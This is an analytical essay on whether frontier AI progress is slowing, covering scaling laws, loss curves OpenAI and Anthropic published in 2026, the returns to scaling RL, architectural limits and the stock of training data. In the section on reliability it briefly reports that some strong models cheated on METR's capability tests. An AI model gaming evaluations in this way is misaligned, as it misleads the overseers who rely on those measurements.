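L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

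The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The last two terms are the penalties, and their sum, about 0.25, is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with ten times the compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. The best split makes the model 2.8 times as large and the training text 3.5 times as long. Both penalties then shrink to about 70 percent of their former size, since 2.8^−0.34 and 3.5^−0.28 are both about 0.7. In general,

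reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b)) = C^(−0.154)

where C is training compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the law predicts:

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10 times as much | 198 billion | 4.9 trillion | 0.173 | 1.863 |
| 100 times as much | 560 billion | 17.5 trillion | 0.122 | 1.812 |
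| 1,000 times as much | 1.6 trillion | 62 trillion | 0.085 | 1.775 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last and costs several times more. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. A tenfold increase takes about a year and a half at the recent growth rate of training compute, but would take almost seven years if budgets stayed flat.

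The 30 percent is approximate. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the DeepMind data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, which put the figure at 34 percent. But under any version of the law, developers should expect smaller gains from each successive tenfold increase, so smaller gains are not evidence that pretraining has stopped working.

Companies fit such formulas to a series of small models, then extrapolate to decide whether a far larger run is worth the money, according to *Scaling Laws*, an online textbook chapter. Few companies still follow the split in the table, though. Frontier developers train on up to 100 times as much text for a given model size as the law recommends, according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Reflection's Beam, for example, had about 1,000 training tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 for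 Chinchilla.

Smaller models take less compute to run, both for customers and during RL, and the scaling law suggests that they perform only slightly worse if trained on more text. A model a fifth of Chinchilla's size would use a fifth of the compute per answer. If it were trained on five times as much text, its loss would be nearly the same with the original constants and about 0.03 higher with the refitted ones.

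The constants also hold only for one training method and one kind of data. Patel and Han estimated how much newer methods and data have improved on them. They trained small models on combinations of typical open training recipes and public text datasets, using one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The better data had the same effect as 12 times the compute, and the better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times. These gains were mostly independent, so together they equal about 44 times the compute, which would remove a little under half of the reducible loss under the Chinchilla exponents.

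These models used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about a ten-millionth of the largest training runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most. They also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made much larger runs possible, an effect their experiment couldn't measure.

### Loss and useful ability

Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most of those tokens are unimportant to the model's users. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that this average falls smoothly during training, even though the loss on individual texts can suddenly jump or drop.

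Even steady improvement on the tokens that matter can produce very different gains in ability. If a model's average loss on the tokens of a correct answer is ℓ, its chance of producing an answer of n tokens word for word is e^(−nℓ). Suppose ℓ starts at 0.05 and falls by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | Loss per token | Chance of a correct 10-token answer | Chance of a correct 100-token answer |
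|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 0.050 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 10 times as much | 0.035 | 70% | 3% |
| 100 times as much | 0.025 | 78% | 9% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.017 | 84% | 18% |

Each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last on short answers, but a larger one on long answers. Someone who tests models with short factual questions could reasonably conclude that progress is slowing, while someone who needs long programs sees it speeding up. The gains on long answers would eventually shrink too, as the score approached 100 percent.

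Errors matter less in real tasks than in this example, because most tasks have many acceptable answers and a model can often correct its mistakes. But a model can also keep getting better at prediction without becoming much more useful, if the remaining loss comes mainly from obscure facts or quirks of formatting.

In an experiment on Llama and Qwen models by Whitfill and colleagues, ten times the effective compute gave a model a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, even though the Chinchilla law would predict only a 30 percent cut in its reducible loss. This suggests that the length of tasks a model can do can grow at a steady exponential rate even as improvements in loss shrink. Diminishing returns in loss are therefore not enough to justify a forecast of ten to twenty percent a year. The forecaster also has to show that a given reduction in loss adds less and less useful ability.

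### The claim that scaling had hit a wall

*Scaling AI*, a late-2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned of sharply diminishing returns. In its main example, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working AI-written programs from about 65 to 75 percent. CSET calculated that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80 percent and a trillion-dollar model 90 percent.

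The same figures look better as failure rates. Each tenfold increase in the budget removes 20% to 30% of the failures, much as the scaling law predicts for reducible loss. CSET also pointed out that people had already beaten these pass rates by using existing models more cleverly. Compute for the largest training runs has continued to grow about fivefold a year, so CSET's other warning, that this growth seemed to be slowing, was premature.

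The argument became much more prominent in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that large models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations or were behind schedule. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

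OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the model as another tenfold increase in pretraining and says OpenAI then quietly retired it. The paper argues that developers had by then turned to RL, which greatly improved reasoning in models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5, and that they played down the end of pretraining scaling.

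None of this evidence included loss figures for frontier models. CSET extrapolated scores on one type of task, the reporters relied on people inside the companies, and the Oxford paper inferred a limit partly from what companies had stopped doing. A company may abandon a large model because it is too expensive to run, even if pretraining went as the scaling law predicted.

### What OpenAI published in 2026

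Pachocki supplied the missing figures on November 22, 2026, to support his proposal for common limits on AI development. He published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models (models as they stand after pretraining), measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of the training data.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. More recent models have gone below 0.8. The typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token is e^(−loss). It was 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for a model with a loss of about 0.76, which Pachocki says began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50 percent.

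The loss suddenly began to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models, with a break in February 2026, and left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one draws the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

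The loss fell unevenly before the break. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in 2022 and early 2023, and then hardly moved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. The average decline of 0.022 a year therefore combines one large improvement with a long stall. The decline in 2026 looks extraordinary compared with the stall, but much less so compared with the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

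GPT-4.5 was the exception during the stall, with a loss of about 0.876, which allows a rough test of the wall theory. If ten times the compute removed 30 percent of GPT-4's reducible loss, the fall of 0.034 would put that reducible loss at about 0.11 and the floor for this test text at about 0.80. OpenAI has since reached 0.76, so either GPT-4.5's training used compute inefficiently or newer methods and data lowered the floor. The Chinchilla exponents, which come from general text, may also not suit program code. In any case, GPT-4.5 was not as close to a hard limit as its disappointing reception suggested.

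In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (November 2026) took OpenAI's data as confirmation that pretraining had kept improving while RL got the attention. That is clearly true of 2026, but harder to reconcile with the flat years before it. Raschka would also like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether each FLOP now brings more improvement or OpenAI used many more FLOPs.

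### Why the loss may have fallen faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research to a much larger supply of chips. The five or six months before GPT-6.2 left time for a few overlapping training runs, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months.

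OpenAI's account fits this fairly well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, describing GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. GPT-5.5 also had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which suggests that OpenAI first returned to that level and only then improved on it. From GPT-4.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, which OpenAI had by November 2026 at the latest, the loss fell by at least 0.066 a year, which is three times the earlier average rather than seven times.

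If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, because catching up can happen only once. Pachocki is more optimistic. He attributes the decline to a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining and thinks a similar series is conceivable as early as 2027. New methods would shift the scaling curve downwards, as better data and designs did in Patel and Han's experiment.

Part of the pattern could come from the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artifact. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that vocabulary split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would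 correspond to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens. The new vocabulary would then account for part of the apparent stall, but a change made in 2024 can't explain a sudden decline in 2026.

The measured improvement also depends on the test text. Adding more code to the training data will probably lower a model's loss on code more than its loss on other writing. And if AI models wrote some of the test text, newer models trained on similar output might predict it unusually well. A second test text of ordinary prose would help show how general the improvement was.

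### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, including Mythos Preview, and its lowest point is the most capable system Anthropic uses internally.

The two charts don't show whether one company's models predict better than the other's. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, explains that each company tests its models on its own code, and one codebase may be more repetitive. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the curves.

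Even the yearly changes in loss depend partly on the units. If Anthropic's vocabulary splits the same code into 30 percent more tokens, its losses per token are all about 23 percent lower, and so are the yearly changes. The ratio between a company's earlier and later pace is more reliable because the units cancel out.

Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. Since Anthropic kept improving over those years with broadly similar technology, OpenAI's stall probably came from a problem specific to OpenAI rather than a general limit on pretraining. The "wall" of 2024 and 2025 may have seemed more universal than it was because OpenAI was the most closely watched developer.

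### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan also set loss beside capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures, as oaoage and Faisal report them, include four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Much of the rise in score from GPT-4o to o3 came from RL, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

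Pretraining loss is still informative about models with similar post-training. GPT-4.5, which many people considered a failure, scored 10 points higher on the index than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model. That is a substantial gain, equal to eight or nine months of progress at the index's average pace since September 2024 of about 14 points a year. Kaplan thinks a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum.

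The two measures also changed at different times. The acceleration in capability that Epoch AI found in 2024 came while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In 2026, OpenAI's loss suddenly fell much faster, but METR sees no corresponding break in the ECI or in its own capability index.

METR offered a possible explanation in a December 5 note by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, which Techkoll describes. A loss test measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, always given the correct preceding text. In most ability tests, a model can write thousands of tokens, try several approaches and revise its work. Models that predict individual tokens equally well may still differ in how well they use these long outputs. OpenAI could have improved its models' use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025, then improved prediction in 2026. If so, gains in the use of long outputs must have slowed in 2026,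 because otherwise the indexes should have accelerated.

METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note, and its notes get less review than its research reports. The hypothesis is consistent with Pachocki's observation that letting a model reason at length does not lower its loss. But the capability indexes could also have missed part of the improvement, because the spacing of their points depends on the benchmarks and formula used.

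### What is left of the ceiling argument

The loss data greatly weaken the case for a pretraining ceiling. OpenAI's loss stalled for almost three years and then fell well below the level of GPT-4.5, while Anthropic's never stalled in the same way. A stall in pretraining also need not stop progress, since OpenAI's models gained more than 20 points while their loss barely moved. A forecaster who expects pretraining to slow frontier AI must therefore also expect RL to stop compensating for stalls in pretraining.

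A rapidly falling loss doesn't rule out a slowdown either. If the ratio between GPT-4.5's improvements over GPT-4o in loss and in points were fixed, a 0.028 drop in loss would correspond to a gain of 10 points. METR's fitted line falls by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, which would correspond to about 40 points. But the best score on the ECI rose by only 20 in the whole year to November, from 154 to 174. That was faster than its average of 14 a year since September 2024, but some of the increase presumably came from RL. The ratio was never likely to be constant, and the two indexes are not identical, but the gap is large enough to make loss a poor substitute for direct measures of ability.

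The next few OpenAI models should show whether the 2026 pace was more than a recovery. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will drop from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five or six months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, that would take roughly three years.

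## Limits of reinforcement learning and of current architectures

OpenAI's models gained more than 20 points on the capability index, largely because of RL and longer reasoning, while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Some forecasters think this was a one-time boost. Developers started with almost no RL compute, so they could multiply it cheaply, but they can't keep doing so once RL costs as much as pretraining. Others argue that current neural networks will never acquire certain abilities, however long developers train them.

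### How little one score teaches

In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In RL on a long task, it may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single score that doesn't show which steps were good.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts numbers on this in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He counts information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. For most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. If p is the model's chance of success, a pass-or-fail score gives

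bits per score = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time, the score carries only 0.08 bits, because a pass is hardly news. For a billion tokens of training, the totals are:

| Type of training | Scores or predictions | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 billion | About 3 billion bits |
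| RL with attempts of 10,000 tokens | 100,000 | At most 100,000 bits |
| RL with attempts of a million tokens | 1,000 | At most 1,000 bits |

Ord considers 10,000 tokens per attempt a reasonable figure for the first reasoning models, and he guesses a million for software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. RL therefore yields less information per token as developers move to longer tasks.

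Reflection's Beam made roughly 100 million attempts during RL. If each was graded only as a pass or fail, RL supplied at most about 100 million bits of information, compared with roughly 70 trillion bits in the pretraining data, yet RL kept improving the model.

A bit of information is evidently a poor unit of ability. Ord himself notes that knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment seldom is. Developers can also award partial credit, although he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score. RL also has to find a good solution only once, because other models can then learn from the written solution token by token, as in distillation. The calculation explains why RL on long tasks is expensive, but it doesn't show where the gains end.

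### When RL stops being cheap

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models to estimate the returns to scaling RL. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL training compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through RL would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 fits this estimate fairly well, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

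By the same rule, ten times the RL compute is worth about as much as letting a model reason for three times as long. This was a bargain while RL made up a tiny part of training. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the price of each tenfold step looks like this:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
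| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Every step brings a similar gain, but the early steps add almost nothing to the training budget, while the later ones multiply it. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected RL to bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5 and then become too expensive to scale much further.

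That would leave longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer. When Ord compared one of Anthropic's first reasoning models with its likely base model, he found that RL had improved the answers somewhat at a given length, but most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, so a $500 million run adds 50 cents to each of a billion answers and 5 cents to each of ten billion. But an answer that takes a dollar's worth of inference compute costs a dollar no matter how many customers there are.

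Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this cost falls quickly for a given level of ability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year, which would offset a thirtyfold increase in one and a half to two years. It warns that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models that account for some of it.

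This answer works well for customers who can wait, but less well at the frontier, where the newest abilities are always at their most expensive. High inference costs should therefore delay the widespread use of a new ability more than its first appearance, because a laboratory that wants to solve one famous problem can pay for an enormous amount of reasoning once.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts with some of the numbers removed, and better RL methods can make the slope much steeper. Neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon slowed in the year after Ord's forecast, which is another reason for doubt. His cost arithmetic holds for a fixed method, but developers keep changing methods, and pretraining has started to improve again.

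### Measured returns to RL compute

Researchers have since measured the returns to RL in public experiments, although on smaller models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question. They describe a training run with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and C is the RL compute used so far. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses four times M achieves 80 percent of the possible gain, and one that uses ten times M achieves 91 percent.

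Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. RL on a fixed set of problems therefore has diminishing returns, and a developer can predict them.

The ceiling depends on the method. In one experiment, a more precise number format for the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent by reducing rounding errors that had interfered with training. A larger model also raised it, as did a different rule for updating the parameters. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs would end up worse in long ones.

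Khatri and colleagues also went through the same set of about 53,000 mathematics problems several times during training. The ceiling they measured is specific to one model, one method and that set of problems. A developer who reaches it can add harder problems, so the curve is not a forecast for frontier AI.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the sigmoid with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps of training almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Most RL runs are too short to distinguish the two curves, so a good fit to either is weak evidence of what would happen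 at ten or a hundred times the compute.

### A sigmoid for the whole field

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) first fits a single curve of the same shape, a sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, plotted by release date from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, is June 6, 2025, before the newest of these models was released.

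Their second model separates two technologies:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" stands for what a model can do without trained reasoning, and "reasoning" for what RL adds. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The base curve inflects on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning curve on June 6, 2026. The two are multiplied, so reasoning can drive growth as the base levels off, and the product looks like steady exponential growth. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such curves flattens after the last inflection. In their view, anyone who extends METR's trend is betting that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive in time.

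This is the clearest statement of the one-time-boost argument, and its predictions can be tested against later models. The single-curve prediction has failed. A sigmoid reaches half its final height at its inflection point. On METR's January 2026 task set, o3 had a horizon of 2 hours in April 2025 and GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours in August, so a curve with its midpoint in June would level off somewhere between 4 and 7 hours. But Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, and by November the best public models had reached 27 hours.

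The two-part model is harder to judge because it stays close to METR's older trend until about July 3, 2026. Doubling GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes every seven months gives about 7 hours by that date. At that point the reasoning curve is near half its final height and the base curve is close to its maximum, so the ceiling should be a little more than twice that horizon, or roughly 15 hours. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, and a similar correction would put the ceiling near 24 hours.

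The 27 hours exceed both figures, the second only slightly, but METR had changed its tasks again. The growth rate is stronger evidence, because METR's November update still found a doubling every 3.6 months, at a point when the two-part model predicts slowing growth. A few more months of data should settle whether the model is right.

The way Ge and colleagues fitted the single curve also favours a slowdown. They minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon is an error of 4 minutes. A 10 percent error on a 2-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which counts nine times as much when squared. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their models on the same data they had fitted, that these models have more adjustable parameters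 than METR's, and that the comparison isn't entirely fair. They offer the sigmoid as a plausible alternative and don't claim that it is a rigorous forecast.

### Whether RL creates abilities

RL would have a lower ceiling if it only made a model more likely to use abilities it already had. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov considers this possibility and cites an experiment in which 1,000 worked examples of reasoning were enough to bring ordinary models close to RL-trained ones. If so little training is enough, pretraining presumably supplied most of the ability.

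He also cites tests that gave models many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1 percent of the time. With a single attempt at each, it solves 25.5 percent on average, and with 1,024 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves both. If RL raises the first chance to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45 percent, but the model can solve only one of the two problems.

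Cheng and colleagues found this pattern often, especially in mathematics, but they also found the reverse, so RL doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL on mathematics alone raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies used in the solutions. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7 percent of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to be sure that these strategies were new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44 percent of cases.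 They also show mathematically that a model can start solving more problems just by using its rare strategies more often.

The distinction matters less in practice than it seems, because turning a strategy that works once in a thousand attempts into one that works most of the time is a large gain in useful ability, and pretraining is again producing better models to start from. The experiments were also small. Cheng and colleagues trained each model on about 1.6 million attempts, compared with 100 million for Beam.

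### Tasks that a computer can't check

Automatic tests exist for proofs and programs, but not for business strategies or the quality of research questions. How broadly RL improves models therefore depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

Ord suspects that what a model learns through reinforcement learning (RL) carries over poorly to other tasks. DeepMind hoped that its game-playing systems of the 2010s would use what they had learned from one Atari game to help with others, but training on one usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind's superhuman Go agent couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining, by contrast, covers nearly every subject people write about. Ord expects the RL era to bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that surprised even the developers of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

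Experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support him. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved the Qwen model's coding but not its performance on every other task. Transfer depended on the combination of original model, training problems and new task.

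Most of these tests have definite answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended work. Direct evidence about such work is also limited. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured may not extend to it, and METR's November results on hard-to-score tasks were mixed.

Instead of relying on transfer, developers can apply RL directly to new fields, and according to Epoch AI, much of their effort since o1 and o3 has gone into this. Each field needs suitable tasks and a way to score them, which developers have to build or buy much as they do training data. If transfer stays weak, progress will probably be fast where companies invest in good scoring and slow where nobody knows how to score the work. This makes growth of ten to twenty percent a year more plausible for some kinds of office work than for software.

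### Claimed limits of the transformer

Some sceptics think the technical ceiling comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed series of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before producing the next token. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results, as people do in long multiplication.

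Epoch AI sees little sign that RL lets a model do more reasoning steps in a single pass through the network. RL mostly helps a model make good use of longer written reasoning. Epoch AI says reasoning within a single pass also seems to be improving exponentially, for reasons other than RL, though this may require larger models. The fixed number of layers makes hard reasoning expensive but not impossible, because a model can write down as many steps as its developer will pay for.

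A more serious limit is that models don't keep learning after deployment. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. It can use instructions, notes and corrections that fit in the text it is reading, but it doesn't build up experience the way an employee does. Developers can't easily fix this by training the model further on each customer's work, because new training can damage old skills. When Cheng and colleagues taught the Gemma model to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions, its scores fell on every benchmark outside mathematics. RL tends to cause less forgetting, apparently because the model learns from its own attempts instead of somebody else's, but RL doesn't prevent forgetting entirely.

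The best evidence from 2026 that this limit is manageable is the length of the tasks models now complete. Software work that takes a skilled person 27 hours usually requires understanding an unfamiliar project, and a model such as Beam can hold a million tokens of notes and files in its context. But the people METR timed were also new to the projects, so the time horizon doesn't test whether a model could match a colleague with two years' experience of the same project, and such experience matters a great deal in many jobs. A lack of on-the-job learning could limit a model's value to employers for years, but it would do less to slow frontier progress because developers keep releasing newly trained models.

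The most damaging evidence on reliability is the gap Naam found between benchmark results and real tasks at OpenAI and Google. Metavert reports that in 2026 some of the strongest models undermined METR's tests by cheating. RL rewards whatever scores well, so cheating is a natural risk, and it does the most harm in open-ended work, where bad results are hard to spot.

However, a single model, Anthropic's Mythos preview, roughly doubled METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. METR's investigators also credit AI assistance with speeding up research at Anthropic, much of which is open-ended. People there still direct and check that work, so this is better evidence that AI is useful in such work than that it can do the work unsupervised. Reliability is improving, though apparently more slowly than the other abilities.

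The claim that AI can't produce original insight has held up much less well. It rested on models' dependence on human text, and the narrowing of strategies under RL seemed consistent with it. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI, after more than a century and a half of failed human attempts. That month, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) also reported that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of work. Proving what specialists had failed to prove for 18 years, let alone for generations, requires ideas that nobody had written down.

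After these results, it is no longer reasonable to argue that AI only recombines what people have already written. But people had posed both problems, and a mathematical proof is about as easy to check as intellectual work gets, so the results don't show that a model can decide which new question is worth asking or develop a theory in a field where experiments take years. A forecaster can still argue that AI will be slow at that kind of work.

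### The Stanford panel's view of scaling

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, makes a similar argument about scaling in its November 2026 report. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve main conclusions. The first is that building models with ever more compute and data drove the chief advances of the past five years, but that this approach is now running into limits on both.

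*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study's panel sees two obstacles: developers are running low on fresh, high-quality data, and the computing power behind frontier models has become too expensive. It thinks future gains will come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Its view is worth taking seriously because its 12 members, led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, include well-known researchers such as Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker.

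Part of it is already true, since Anthropic credits much of its recent progress to algorithms. The claim about cost is less convincing. Frontier compute is expensive, but the leading companies were still multiplying their spending on it in late 2026.

The panel and Ord also differ on reasoning time, which both expect to become the main use of additional compute. The panel presents this as the new frontier, while Ord worries that it gives models more time without making them more intelligent. Epoch AI's figures on falling inference costs support the panel's view, at least for abilities that are a year or two old.

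The AI100 panel does not forecast slow progress, so anyone who cites it to support growth of ten to twenty percent a year is using its first conclusion and ignoring its last. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if that pace continues. It says AI is already transforming fields that people had thought beyond its reach, including mathematics and software.

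## The supply of training data and its substitutes

The AI100 panel also thinks that new high-quality data is running short. Training sets have more than doubled in size every year, while the stock of public text grows at most 10 percent a year, so a single training run will eventually need all of it. How much this slows frontier AI depends on when it happens and on how well other data can replace new text.

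### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the standard estimate of the stock, and they revised it in 2024. They start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

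All three inputs are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The central estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or repetition. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) conclude from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it without making their models noticeably worse. They then multiply the usable part by three to five, because developers can usefully train a model on the same text several times. They estimate the resulting "effective stock" at around 300 trillion tokens. This figure already includes repetition, since it represents roughly 80 trillion different tokens, each used about four times.

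The largest known training sets of 2024 had 10 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of training compute and expected a single run to use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Epoch AI later put the growth at 2.7-fold a year and thought public text might run out before 2030. GO-Science repeated both figures in June 2026.

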